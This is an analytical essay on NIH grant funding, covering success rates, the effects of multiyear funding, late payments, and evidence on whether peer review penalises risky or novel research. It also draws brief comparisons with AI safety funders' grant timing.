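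Success rates also vary by institute. In fiscal 2024 the rate was 13.4% at the National Cancer Institute and 31.5% at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, according to *FY2024 Success Rates for the Eight Largest NIH Institutes* (2025), a fact sheet from the advocacy group ACT for NIH. A year later, the average rate across the NIH fell to about the cancer institute's 2024 level.

Berg's history of the NIH success rate suggests that grants in a fast-growing field may become harder to win when funding stops growing. Congress roughly doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, and the success rate rose a little. Within a couple of years of the growth ending, the rate had fallen from over 30% to 20% or less, because applications increased fastest just after the doubling. Berg observes that the rate has stayed close to that level since, although the budget began growing again in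 2016.

According to Manifund's figures, AI safety grants may more than triple between 2025 and 2026. If they then level off, many organisations that hired staff in 2026 will ask for renewals in 2028 and 2029, when funders have little new money. The parallel with the NIH is loose, since a foundation, unlike the NIH, can draw on its endowment in a bad year. But a two-year grant from a boom year may still be harder to renew than it was to win.

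### Paying for a whole grant in advance

Part of the fall in NIH awards in 2025 came from a change in accounting. Under multiyear funding, the NIH sets aside the full cost of a grant in its first year. In an example from The Scientist, a four-year R01 at $250,000 a year takes $1 million from that year's budget instead of $250,000. The recipient gets the same total, but three similar grants may have to wait, because the extra $750,000 would have covered their first year.

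The shortage is temporary, but it lasts longer than one might expect. Suppose an institute has $4 million a year and makes only four-year grants of $250,000 a year. Under yearly funding, it starts four grants a year and has 16 running at any time. If it switches completely to multiyear funding, it must still pay the instalments on its old grants.

| Year after the switch | Owed on old grants | Left for new grants | New grants | Grants running |
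|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | $1 million | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | $2 million | $2 million | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | $1 million | $3 million | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | $0 | $4 million | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | $0 | $4 million | 4 | 13 |
| 6 | $0 | $4 million | 4 | 15 |
| 7 | $0 | $4 million | 4 | 16 |

The institute is back to four new grants a year by the fourth year, but the number of funded laboratories doesn't recover until the seventh. Its total spending doesn't fall. The difference is money it has promised to laboratories but they haven't yet used.

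The NIH made only a partial switch. From June 2025, it had to spend half of its remaining money for new and renewed research project grants on awards that it funded in full. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report by the Association of American Medical Colleges, estimates that fully funded multiyear grants made up 10% of competitive research project grants in fiscal 2024, 25% in 2025 and 22% in 2026. The money committed to them rose from $964 million to $2.1 billion, then fell to $1.9 billion. Congress had capped the 2026 amount at the 2025 level.

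Many of these grants were small two-year R21s, which made up nearly half of the total number in 2024 and 2025 and 56% in 2026. Paying an R21 in advance commits only one extra year of money. R01s made up less than a fifth of the grants, but they accounted for 42% of the dollars in both 2025 and 2026.

The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) concludes that multiyear funding "likely contributed" to the drop in awards. By Berg's figures, the money the NIH committed beyond the first year of a grant grew by about $1 billion between 2024 and 2025. At the average size of a research project grant in 2024, that would have paid for the first year of about 1,700 more grants. The number awarded fell by about 2,100, so multiyear funding could explain around four-fifths of the fall, although Berg's figures also include some grants of other kinds.

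In return, scientists can spend the money faster and don't have to wait for a yearly release. Berg thinks these benefits are slight, since by his figures yearly releases came through 98% to 99% of the time, and he suspects that the policy is a pretext for cutting research. But that rate describes the past, and a guarantee is worth more to a scientist who has watched the NIH cancel or delay other people's money. The guarantee is still incomplete, because the cash stays in the Treasury until the university spends it, and AAMC notes that the scientist must still file a progress report every year.

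### The steep fall that forecasters expected in 2026

In early 2026 there was good reason to expect a second bad year. NIH's budget request had forecast a success rate of 7.3%, and the article in The Scientist forecast two to three years of far fewer new awards. Berg predicted that multiyear funding would reduce the number of new and renewed grants by about 1,000, or 10%. Grant Witness counted 767 new and competitively renewed NIH awards by 6 March, compared with 2,630 by the same date a year earlier.

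The number of awards then recovered. At the end of March it was still 34% below the previous year's level, but by the end of May it was higher. The NIH made 15,680 competitive awards of all kinds in fiscal 2026, only 2% fewer than in 2024, after a 19% fall in 2025 (AAMC). The number of early-stage investigators who won R01-equivalent grants rose from 1,144 to a record 1,648, according to the NIH.

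The forecasts were wrong to different degrees. The 7.3% figure came from the budget request, which proposed the 40% cut that Congress rejected. The writer in The Scientist knew the final budget but was still too pessimistic, at least about 2026. Berg's prediction is harder to fault, because he was comparing 2026 with what it would have been under normal levels of multiyear funding, not with 2025. His model implied about 8,800 research project grants, up from 8,161 the year before. But if those grants recovered as fully as awards in general, there were about 10,000, and he was too pessimistic as well.

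The recovery happened partly because the NIH had fewer old grants to pay for. Its awards of all kinds, including yearly instalments, fell from roughly 64,000 in 2024 to 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026. Without the competitive awards, the totals were about 48,000, 45,500 and 41,000. Some instalments are missing because the NIH had already paid for the grants in full, so their holders lost nothing. Researchers did lose funding where the NIH ended grants early or never started them in 2025.

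The NIH has not yet published a success rate for 2026. If it made 10,000 research project grants and received as many applications as in 2025, the rate would be about 16%. If applications grew by another 13%, it would be about 14%. Either rate would be higher than in 2025 but lower than in 2024.

### Late payments

Late payments can also cause problems for grant holders. Yearly NIH payments used to arrive about a week early so that laboratories had no gap in funding, according to WXXI News. In fiscal years 2021 to 2024, 0.7% of them came 90 or more days late. The share rose to 3.9% in 2025 and was 2.7% in 2026, shortly before that fiscal year ended.

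These percentages are small, but a grantee faces the risk every year. At the old rate, someone with a five-year grant had about a 3% chance that at least one of the four payments after the first would be three months late. That chance would be 15% if the 2025 rate continued and 10% if the 2026 rate did.

Three months matters because universities lend bridge money for a limited time. Ryan Gutenkunst, who heads a biology department at the University of Arizona, told WXXI News that the window is 90 days. His payment came two and a half months late, and by then he had begun to plan whom he would let go. The university covered the gap, and he kept his staff. He added that longer delays have made some institutions more reluctant to lend at all.

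Late yearly payments are still much less common than the gaps at competitive renewal that Tham and colleagues studied, which affected about a fifth of renewed R01s even when the NIH was working normally.

AI safety funders don't publish figures on late payments. The worst known case is the FTX Future Fund, which went bankrupt before paying some of its grantees. In the summer of 2026, applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund faced possible delays while the fund reorganised. Decision times are easier to compare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its 2026 recommendations between September and November, a few months after applications closed, and Lightcone Commons allowed two months for its first round. Both are quicker than the NIH, which takes 8 to 20 months.

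Even a short wait for a decision can be too long for someone on a short grant. If a funder takes two months to decide, a researcher on a six-month stipend has to apply by the fourth month, with little finished work to show. An independent researcher also has no university to lend them money if the decision comes late.

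## Does NIH peer review punish risk and novelty?

The NIH renews risky grants less often than safe ones, probably in part because reviewers are cautious. The evidence on novelty is mixed. Novel grants have better odds of renewal at the NIH, but in an experiment at a medical school, experts gave novel proposals lower scores. Nearly all of this research examines how experts judge proposals, and hardly any measures the effects of depending on one funder, which is the part that would apply to a foundation without review panels.

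### Risk and novelty are different

A risky project is one whose outcome is unusually uncertain, and a novel one uses new ideas or new combinations of ideas. Risk and novelty often go together, but Azoulay and Greenblatt give examples of each without the other. In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium, rather than stress or acid, caused stomach ulcers. The idea contradicted decades of medical opinion, but it was easy to test. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis. The example of risk without novelty is Judah Folkman's early work on how tumours obtain a blood supply. Other scientists thought his findings so uncertain and hard to build on that few followed them up for over a decade, by which time the subject was no longer new.

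A funder can therefore favor new ideas and still avoid risk by picking the ones that will probably work. Scientists have a similar incentive, because universities promote people for original work but a laboratory with nothing to publish may lose its grant.

### Four measures of risk

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied R01s and similar grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2015. They divided each grant into cycles, each running from one competitive review to the next. Their sample has 103,164 cycles held by 37,222 investigators, and 45.2% of the cycles ended in a competitive renewal.

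Nobody records how risky a grant is, so the economists inferred it from the papers that acknowledged the grant's support. They used four measures:

- Extreme tail outcomes: the gap in citation rank between the grant's most cited and least cited papers. A scientist who gambles should have more hits and more flops.
- Disruption: how far later research cites a paper while ignoring the older work that the paper itself cites. Each grant gets the score of its most disruptive paper.
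- Pivoting: the share of keyword pairs in the grant's papers that the investigator had not used in the previous five years. If someone who has only studied deafness in mice publishes on deafness in zebrafish, "deafness and zebrafish" is a new pair.
- Standing out: the share of keyword pairs that appear in no other funded proposal from the same institute, study section and year.

They then compared renewal rates after adjusting for the investigator's age, gender, degree, past citations and past NIH funding, as well as the university's NIH funding, the year, the cycle length, the institute and the study section. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

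| Measure | Safest tenth, compared with the middle | Riskiest tenth, compared with the middle | Gap between safest and riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme tail outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

These differences are large, given that fewer than half of all cycles end in renewal. The 9.5-point gap, for example, means the riskiest grants were about a fifth less likely to be renewed than the safest.

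On every measure, though, the safest grants gained more than the riskiest ones lost. For disruption, four-fifths of the gap comes from the safe end, and the most disruptive grants of all did better than those just below them. The results describe a reward for playing very safe at least as much as a punishment for gambling. (The disruption measure ranks papers against all of biomedicine rather than against other grants, so its "tenths" don't contain equal numbers of grants.)

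Renewal rates rose with novelty by about as much as they fell with risk, and accounting for novelty hardly changed the penalty for risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had first appeared anywhere in the biomedical literature within the previous three years. But a new keyword pair can reflect fashion as well as originality. When a promising technique appears, many laboratories adopt it within a year or two, and a panel then has good reason to expect it to work.

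All of these figures come from the February 2025 version of the paper, which defined risk as uncertainty about whether a project would succeed. In the latest revision, Azoulay and Greenblatt keep the main finding but define risk taking as a choice made in advance, to commit to a project whose possible outcomes range more widely, or are less well understood or charted, than those of the alternatives. The new definition is better for judging a funder, which should care about what scientists chose and not how lucky they were. But it is hard to apply, since nobody can observe disruption or extreme citation counts until the work is finished.

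The revised abstract is also more cautious. It says only that the penalty "tends to be" sharper for novel research, while the February abstract reported a larger penalty for new investigators and for novel research. Some estimates of the gap had already shrunk in the two years after Azoulay's 2023 paper for the think tank Brookings, from 7.7 to 6.9 points for pivoting and from 6.1 to 4.0 for standing out.

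### Other explanations for the lower renewal rates

Panels might put risky projects at a disadvantage simply by judging results. Suppose a panel renews 90% of grants that produce a breakthrough, 50% of those with ordinary results and 35% of failures. A safe project that always gives ordinary results has a 50% chance of renewal. A risky project with a 20% chance of a breakthrough and an 80% chance of failure has a 46% chance, even though the panel has nothing against risk itself and rewards breakthroughs. Telling the panel's members to be bolder would achieve nothing unless they also became more forgiving of failure.

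Azoulay and Greenblatt tried to separate the two by adjusting for how many papers each grant produced and how prestigious the journals were. Some of the penalties shrank, but none disappeared. The adjustment isn't clearly an improvement, because publishing less is one way a risky choice might lead a scientist to lose the renewal.

Some grants also ended because their holders never applied for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt think this was uncommon, because the NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications in 2015 and 35.9% of the grants in their sample won renewal that year. But the two rates could be similar even if many grantees never applied. If everyone who applied could try twice, with a 34.5% chance each time, 57% of them would eventually succeed, and a renewal rate of 35.9% would then mean that more than a third of grantees never applied. Scientists who had taken risks may have been especially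 likely to give up, which would still be a drawback of the system but not a decision by reviewers.

Other explanations fit the evidence less well. The penalty for pivoting was about the same when the original proposal had announced the change of direction, which suggests that panels were not simply penalising scientists for departing from the project they had promised. Nor was the penalty confined to chemists or engineers with only an occasional interest in medicine. The economists also estimated that unmeasured differences between grants would have to matter more than the measured ones to explain the results away. They still describe their findings as associations rather than proof that risk causes rejection.

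The sample leaves out applications that the NIH initially rejected and grants that produced no papers. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the true penalty is therefore larger, since the first panel had probably removed the riskiest ideas. That is plausible, but a panel may also be more cautious about renewing a grant with disappointing results than about funding a new proposal. In the Brookings paper, Azoulay suggested that the NIH use its own records of unfunded applications to settle the question.

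The penalty exists across the NIH's institutes, and it stayed fairly stable in size over the 35 years, even though R01s became much harder to win. This is some evidence that a shortage of money is not the main reason for the NIH's caution, although NIH policies changed over the same period and could have hidden an effect of tighter funding.

### Experiments on reviewers

Experiments can show what reviewers do when only one thing changes, though most have used people and money from outside the NIH. In *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) added an experiment to a leading medical school's grant competition for research on an endocrine disease. They randomly assigned about 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 faculty members, which produced 2,130 evaluations. Evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

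Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword combinations that had never appeared in the published literature. A one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. The evaluators' doubts about feasibility explained less than half of the drop. The researchers thought that experts had trouble assessing unfamiliar ideas, and found less support for the suspicion that the experts were protecting their own work from competition.

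This seems to contradict the reward for novelty at the NIH, since both studies measured novelty by new keyword combinations. The main difference is probably timing. The medical school's evaluators read ideas that nobody had tried yet. The novel grants in Azoulay and Greenblatt's sample had already passed one review and produced publications, so by renewal their ideas were still new but less uncertain. If timing explains the difference, the experiment measured a penalty for novelty and risk together.

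The evaluators in that experiment worked alone, but NIH reviewers also hear each other's opinions. Lane and colleagues tested how this affects scores in *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022). They ran experiments in two grant competitions at a research university, with 369 evaluators from seven universities, 97 projects and 761 evaluations. Evaluators scored a project, saw scores attributed to other reviewers, and could then change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the other scores were higher or lower. Evaluators lowered their scores after seeing lower ones by more than they raised them after seeing higher ones, and those who saw lower scores looked for further weaknesses. A risky project is likely to have at least one harsh critic, so sharing opinions should hurt it more than a project that everyone mildly likes.

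*Peer review* (Gallo and Schmaling, 2022) came closer to NIH review than these panels, which were not the NIH's. Its participants were 605 experienced reviewers, about 95% of whom had reviewed for the NIH in the previous three years. Each read two invented summaries of R01 applications, like those a panel member hears from a colleague who has studied the proposal, and scored both on the NIH's nine-point scale. One summary described no weaknesses, and the other described risks from the experimental approach, the investigator's inexperience, or both.

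The risky summary got a worse score than the flawless one from 65% of reviewers when the risk lay in the investigator, 79% when it lay in the approach, and 88% when it lay in both. This isn't evidence of bias. Even a reviewer with no dislike of risk should prefer the flawless project, because the two promised equally important results and the risky one was less likely to deliver them. In one version, for instance, bad results from the first set of experiments would have made the rest impossible.

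A more worrying result from the same experiment is that reviewers' ratings of significance and innovation had less influence on the overall score when the project was risky, even though every version of the text described both as strengths. So an exciting idea may improve the score of a flawed plan less than that of a sound one. Reviewers also disagreed more about riskier summaries. Fewer than 8% of the people whom Gallo and Schmaling invited completed the survey, and those who did read only a few hundred words and had no discussion, so the size of these effects on a real panel is uncertain.

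Disagreement matters because the NIH averages its reviewers' scores. On its scale, where 1 is best, an application scored 3, 3 and 3 has the same average as one scored 1, 1 and 7. The average doesn't show that the second has two passionate supporters. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked a large sample of active biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical proposals with different sets of scores. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that reviewers disagreed about. Carson and colleagues estimate that following this preference would change about 10% of decisions on applications near the funding cut-off.

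The participants in *Choose Your Moments* answered as scientists rather than as NIH reviewers, and they risked nothing by being adventurous because the money was imaginary. Still, the result suggests that the averaging rule could make a panel more conservative than its members. If the NIH dropped each application's worst score before averaging, the divisive proposal in the example would easily beat the safe one.

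### What Howard Hughes investigators did differently

The best-known evidence that funding can encourage risk comes from *Incentives and creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compares two groups of elite scientists. The first was 73 people whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The second was 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and so might plausibly have become Hughes investigators too. The economists gave more weight to the prize winners whose careers had most resembled those of the Hughes appointees before their appointment, then compared how each group's output changed.

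The Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1% in their field. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. The economists read the combination of more hits and more flops as a sign of greater risk taking. If Hughes had only been good at spotting rising stars, its investigators should have had more hits without the extra flops. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the number of flops rose roughly in line with the total number of papers, and someone who publishes 39% more will usually publish more bad papers as well.

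Even if Hughes funding did make these scientists bolder, the study can't show which part of the arrangement was responsible. Hughes funded people, with appointments that lasted five years at the time. The first renewal was lenient, and scientists who lost the appointment got about two years of reduced support. The typical R01 was shorter, paid for a specific project and ended abruptly if the next application failed. Hughes investigators could also hold NIH grants, so some of them had two major funders while their counterparts had one.

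Hughes also uses peer review, but Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, point out that Hughes judges scientists mainly by their recent work, whereas an NIH study section judges a plan for future work. The two funders therefore differ in their kind of peer review as well as in grant length, budget and penalties for failure. Comparing them supports the view that secure, flexible money leads to more ambitious research, but it doesn't show that NIH reviewers dislike risk.

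### Journals, and whether scores predict anything

Some evidence suggests that peer review in general is not hostile to new ideas. Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals: *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals. They counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that are rarely cited together. The acceptance rate was 6.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of submissions than for the least novel fifth. Among manuscripts with similar reviewer recommendations, editors also favoured the more novel ones.

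But journal reviewers can see a project's results, while grant reviewers have to predict them. By the time a risky project reaches a journal, its author knows that it worked, and many failed projects never become manuscripts. So journals' preference for novelty is consistent with the NIH's treating novelty better in renewals than in new applications, but it is little evidence of how a panel will treat an untested proposal. Journal editors can also overrule a single hostile reviewer.

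A panel's caution would be easier to defend if its scores identified the best research. Li and Agha studied whether scores predict research output, using 137,215 R01s funded from 1980 to 2008 (their work appears in the annotated edition *Does peer review choose the best science?*). Among these grants, a score about 10 percentile points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer highly cited papers. The relationship remained after they adjusted for the investigator's past record, which suggests that reviewers learned something from the proposals themselves.

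Fang and Casadevall replied that the result depends on including grants with fairly poor scores. They and a colleague reanalysed the grants with the best 20% of scores and found that, within this group, scores predicted productivity barely better than chance. Both findings can be true, because NIH reviewers mainly have trouble ranking strong applications. At recent success rates, most of the hard decisions fall in the range where scores are poor predictors of productivity.

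Neither side measured risk, and both studied only funded grants. Still, the dispute weakens the defence that panels penalise risky applications because they can foresee the failures, since panels may not be able to tell which strong applications will turn out best.

### How much caution is reasonable?

Some penalty on risk would be sensible even for a perfect funder. A project with an 80% chance of producing a result worth 1 unit is worth 0.8 units on average, while one with a 10% chance of producing 5 units is worth only 0.5. A funder that doesn't mind risk would still prefer the first. Scientists also tend to be optimistic about their own ideas, so a reviewer may be right to think that a chance the applicant puts at 10% is really 3%.

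The usual case for risky research assumes that the biggest discoveries come from the least certain projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt adopt that assumption but admit that the evidence for it is limited. The Human Genome Project, for example, was very valuable even though it was very likely to succeed. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) note in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* that progress typically comes from incremental improvements to existing methods and ideas. A funder that supported only risky projects would leave much of that incremental work undone.

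The best reason to think the NIH is too cautious is its size. If it funded 10,000 independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success, it would expect 1,000 successes, and the actual number would almost always fall between 940 and 1,060. A laboratory with one such project has a 90% chance of failing. The NIH can ignore the uncertainty of any single project and consider only the average, but its grantees can't. It makes renewal depend on how one project turned out, which leaves the risk with the people least able to bear it.

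Azoulay and Greenblatt offer evidence that the penalty goes beyond what is reasonable. It was larger for new investigators on most of their measures, and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences. They argue that this is backwards, because a funder knows least about newcomers and so can learn the most by funding them. Panels could reply that a strong record is what makes a risky plan credible. Azoulay and Greenblatt's argument is more convincing for novel fields, where nobody has a record yet, but in the revised paper they are more hesitant about their result for those fields.

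Their other test uses outcomes after renewal. If panels hold risky projects to a higher standard, the risky projects that are renewed should do better than the safe ones. Papers from riskier renewed grants did receive more citations in patents, on all four measures. But the relationship reversed for extreme tail outcomes after they adjusted for the grant's earlier productivity. The test also compares averages, and a few enormous successes may raise the average for risky projects even if the panel applied the same standard to everyone. Patent citations are also an odd measure of success for basic research.

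The NIH could reasonably be cautious with R01s if it took its risks elsewhere, and it does have special programs for high-risk research, such as the Pioneer Award. In 2021 these programs made 106 awards worth $329 million over five years, which was only 1.4% of the number of R01-equivalent awards and 1.8% of the money. In another paper for Brookings (2023), Stephan and Franzoni doubt that the much more common R21 fills the gap. R21 grants are small and short, and scientists often need publishable results from them quickly to prepare an R01 application.

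### Projects that nobody proposes

A funder's bias can shape research by changing which proposals scientists write. Suppose a scientist has time to write one application. A safe proposal has a 20% chance of funding, and a risky one that the scientist likes slightly better has a 17% chance. The scientist will probably write the safe one, and so will most others in the same position. A difference of three percentage points can therefore keep most of the risky proposals from being submitted, and the review panel's records will contain little evidence of this.

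This choice depends on what applicants believe. The Nobel laureate Roger Kornberg, whom Fang and Casadevall quote, complained that work had to be almost certain of success to win funding. The renewal data don't support so extreme a claim, since even the riskiest tenth of grants on Azoulay and Greenblatt's measures won renewal around 40% of the time. But applicants hear complaints like Kornberg's more often than they see renewal statistics. *National Academies Workshop on Disruptive Innovation* (Neely, 2026) reports that speakers at the May 2026 event still worried that research systems reward predictability and short-term output. If scientists overestimate the penalty, their self-censorship could do more harm than the reviewers do.

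The figure people usually quote on self-censorship comes from Fast Grants, a private program that funded Covid-19 research within days of receiving an application. Its founders, Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu, surveyed the recipients in 2021, and 78% of respondents said they would change their research substantially if grant agencies' demands didn't constrain them. The changes would include more ambitious programs, new topics and hypotheses that others thought unlikely to succeed.

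The 78% is poor evidence about biomedical scientists in general. Everyone surveyed had applied to an unusual new funder and won a grant, so they may have been more frustrated with the NIH, or more adventurous, than the average scientist. They were also answering people who had just funded them and were known critics of slow grantmaking. The question also removed every constraint at once, so a scientist might want to change direction because of cautious panels, short grants or paperwork, or just because anyone with unlimited money would do something different. The survey makes self-censorship plausible but can't show how much of it is due to peer review.

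Scientists may also take more risks than their proposals suggest. *Three thoughts on "high-risk" research*, an essay from the Good Science Project, describes how people with money for straightforward work divert some of it to test new ideas. If an idea works, the results support the next application. If it fails, they may struggle to continue even the original project. If scientists work this way, their cautious proposals are partly a formality, and the amount of risky research depends on how much spare money a grant leaves. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's data, only 40% of the papers that investigators published during a grant cycle acknowledged that grant, which is consistent with scientists having several sources of funding.

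### Panels or dependence?

If panels cause the NIH's caution, a foundation without panels should avoid it, however dominant the foundation is, but if the cause is dependence on one funder, the foundation will have the same problem. None of the studies above varied the number of funders available to a scientist, so none measured the effect of dependence directly.

The clearest panel effects appear in Lane and colleagues' experiment and Carson and colleagues' survey. Divisive projects suffer when panels average scores and when critics influence the other reviewers. A program officer who can back a project alone avoids both problems. There is also some evidence from Europe that panels can be conservative even where scientists have other funders. The European Research Council uses panels and explicitly asks for high-risk research, and many of its applicants can also apply to a national agency.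 Veugelers and colleagues found in a 2021 study, cited by Stephan and Franzoni, that applicants to the Council with a record of unusually novel work were less likely to win, especially early in their careers.

The bias that Boudreau and colleagues found can arise without a panel or a dominant funder. Their evaluators worked alone, and a medical school funded the grants. A foundation could introduce the same bias by asking outside experts for advice or by hiring program officers who think like those experts. It could also hire people who think differently, so whether it has this bias depends on its staff and can't be determined from the NIH's record.

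Two mechanisms do depend on one funder's dominance, and would carry over to a foundation that makes decisions in a completely different way. One is self-censorship. When a single funder provides most of the money, everyone has a reason to propose what they think it likes, whether a study section or one program officer decides. With several funders of similar size and different tastes, a scientist with a risky idea could send it to the most sympathetic one. The other is the damage failure does to a career. A scientist whose risky project has failed can recover if another funder might pay for the next one, but is in serious trouble if the disappointed funder is the only one.

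Evidence on how strong these effects are in biomedicine is thin and points both ways. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) compared applicants just above and just below the NIH's funding cut-offs. Winning a grant led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, partly because many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. This suggests that scientists depend on any one NIH grant less than they fear. But an older study by Chubin and Hackett, cited by Boudreau and colleagues, found that between a third and a half of scientists whose first application failed stopped pursuing that line of research. Counting papers would miss this effect, which matters most here, because a scientist can move to a safer subject after a rejection and keep publishing at nearly the same rate.

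Azoulay and Greenblatt also hypothesize, without testing it, that the NIH's caution could "contaminate" other funders. Scientists who have learned to write safe proposals for the NIH may send the same ones to foundations, and trainees in NIH-funded laboratories may come to think that good science means safe projects. The hypothesis would apply to any dominant funder, whether or not it uses review panels.

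The NIH's own laboratories may offer a better test. The agency spends roughly a tenth as much on them as on outside grants, and reviews their scientists mainly on past work, according to Fang and Casadevall. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, in *NIH Peer Review*, describe this internal program as a source of long-term funding meant for high-risk research. Its scientists depend on the NIH even more than R01 holders do, but they don't have to persuade a study section that their next project will work. If they take more risks than similar scientists at universities, then how a dominant funder reviews and renews its grants matters more than its dominance.

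## Which research does NIH money favour?

NIH money goes disproportionately to basic science and to ideas that are roughly 10 to 25 years old. Applications on some topics succeed almost four times as often as those on others, and spending on a disease only loosely follows the harm it does. Reviewers' preferences explain part of this pattern, but Congress and applicants also shape it. The NIH can move money between topics within a year, but most scientists take much longer to change what they study.

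### How old are the ideas?

As a professor at Stanford, Jay Bhattacharya, now the NIH's director, studied how often the NIH funds work that tries out new ideas. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020), in *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science*, searched the titles and abstracts of more than 24 million biomedical papers for terms from a medical vocabulary of over 5 million. They dated each term by the year it first appeared in the literature, and judged how recent a paper's ideas were by its newest term. Then they checked which papers by American first authors acknowledged NIH money.

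The NIH funded more than 60% of papers published from 2010 to 2016 whose newest idea was 10 to 25 years old. It funded about 50% of those that used a very recent idea, and about the same share of those that relied entirely on long-established ideas. In the 1990s, papers that used the newest ideas were at least as likely to have NIH funding as those that relied on the oldest, but by the 2010s they were less likely.

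Much of the NIH's apparent preference for newer ideas comes from the fields it supports. For example, it funds a lot of genomics, where most ideas are new. When Packalen and Bhattacharya compared work in the same research area and on the same type of idea, newer ideas received only slightly more NIH support than old ones, and the very newest received markedly less than average. An earlier version of their study, *Does the NIH Fund Edge Science?* (2018), estimated that the NIH would have funded novel and traditional work equally often if it had funded basic and clinical work equally often.

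A preference for basic science can be reasonable, because companies have little reason to pay for discoveries they can't sell. This was one of the main arguments for government research funding after the Second World War. But reviewers may take the preference too far. Sampat quotes a complaint from a 1976 congressional investigation that NIH peer review had "a strong bias for basic scientific inquiry and a disdain for applied research."

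The study's main weakness is that it covers published papers rather than applications, so its results reflect what scientists proposed as well as what the NIH preferred, as Packalen and Bhattacharya acknowledge. The comparison group is also unusual. Among American papers from the 2010s, 46% acknowledged NIH money and fewer than 6% acknowledged any other funder, so most of the papers without NIH support reported no grant at all. Many came from companies or hospitals. Papers that mentioned a new drug were much less likely to have NIH funding than those that mentioned only older drugs. This may be a sensible division of labour, since drug companies pay for most trials of new drugs.

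Some of the delay is also unavoidable, because review, research and publication take time. An idea is no longer brand-new when the first papers from a grant to study it appear. This doesn't explain why the newest ideas lost ground after the 1990s, unless winning a grant took longer in the 2010s.

Azoulay and Greenblatt's finding that novel grants have better odds of renewal does not necessarily contradict Packalen and Bhattacharya's. Azoulay and Greenblatt compared NIH grants with each other, while Packalen and Bhattacharya compared NIH-funded papers with other papers. The NIH could favour its most novel grants at renewal and still fund a smaller share of the newest work than of slightly older work.

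### Why some topics do better than others

In *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (2019), Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues used software to sort 157,549 R01 applications from 2011 to 2015 into 150 topics by the words they contained. Overall, 16.3% of the applications succeeded. The rate was 28.7% for a topic whose typical words were "odor," "olfactory" and "chemosensory," and 7.5% for one with "ovary," "fertility" and "reproductive." The award rates for 56 topics differed from the average by more than chance would easily explain.

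Black scientists won R01 grants less often than white scientists (10.7% of applications against 17.7%). One study found that more than a third of Black scientists' applications fell into eight topics, many of them concerned with health disparities and ways to help patients directly. Six of the eight had below-average award rates. Among applications that panels discussed, topic choice accounted for about a fifth of the funding gap.

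Hoppe and colleagues attributed the differences between topics to reviewers' preferences. They argued that a topic can do badly only if many study sections mark it down, because the NIH spreads applications on a topic over as many as 49 of them. They also found that the least successful topics typically produced more influential papers, as measured by citations, than the most successful ones. Reviewers may have held unpopular topics to a higher standard, or the institutes responsible for those topics may have had less money and funded only their very best applications.

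A 2021 reanalysis supports the second explanation. Its lead author, Michael Lauer, was then in charge of the NIH's outside grants and had also worked on the original study. He and his colleagues found that reviewers scored the topics Black scientists favoured about as well as other topics. Applications on those topics failed more often mainly because they went to institutes with lower award rates. Congress sets most institutes' budgets separately, so a scientist's chances depend partly on which institute is responsible for the subject. The deafness and communication disorders institute handles most research on smell, and the child health institute handles most research on fertility. The large gap between those two topics may therefore be due more to budgets than to reviewers' interests.

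### Does the money follow disease?

Congress has long preferred to fund research on diseases that voters fear. Sampat repeats a story that a congressman asked about the National Microbiological Institute, "Whoever died of microbiology?" Congress renamed it the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases in 1955.

Researchers usually measure a disease's burden in disability-adjusted life years, which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with illness, weighted by severity. American Action Forum summarises two studies that compared burden with NIH spending. In the first, by Gillum and colleagues, burden explained 39% of the variation in funding between diseases in 1996 and 33% in 2006. HIV/AIDS received 10% of the money but caused 1% of the burden, while depression, injuries and chronic lung disease received less than their burden would predict. In the second,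 by Ballreich and colleagues, burden explained 29% of the variation in 2019, and a disease's funding in 2008 predicted its 2019 funding better than its burden did.

Spending shouldn't necessarily match disease burden. HIV does relatively little harm in the United States partly because past research produced good treatments, and scientists may have no promising leads on a disease that does great harm. Research also often helps people with diseases other than the one it was meant for. Sampat cites an estimate by Azoulay and colleagues that about half of the extra company patents resulting from NIH funding concern diseases outside the funding institute's main area.

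The NIH's tendency to keep funding the same fields is harder to defend. Some persistence is reasonable, because a field with many trained scientists and working laboratories will produce more good applications than a neglected one. But it also means that a neglected disease tends to stay neglected, because few people build careers on a subject with little money.

### Star scientists and repeat winners

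In 2012 Joshua Nicholson and John Ioannidis asked in *Nature* whether the NIH was funding the scientists behind the most influential research. They looked at life science papers published since 2001 with at least 1,000 citations and checked whether the American lead authors held NIH grants. About three in five had no current grant as a principal investigator, the person formally in charge of a project.

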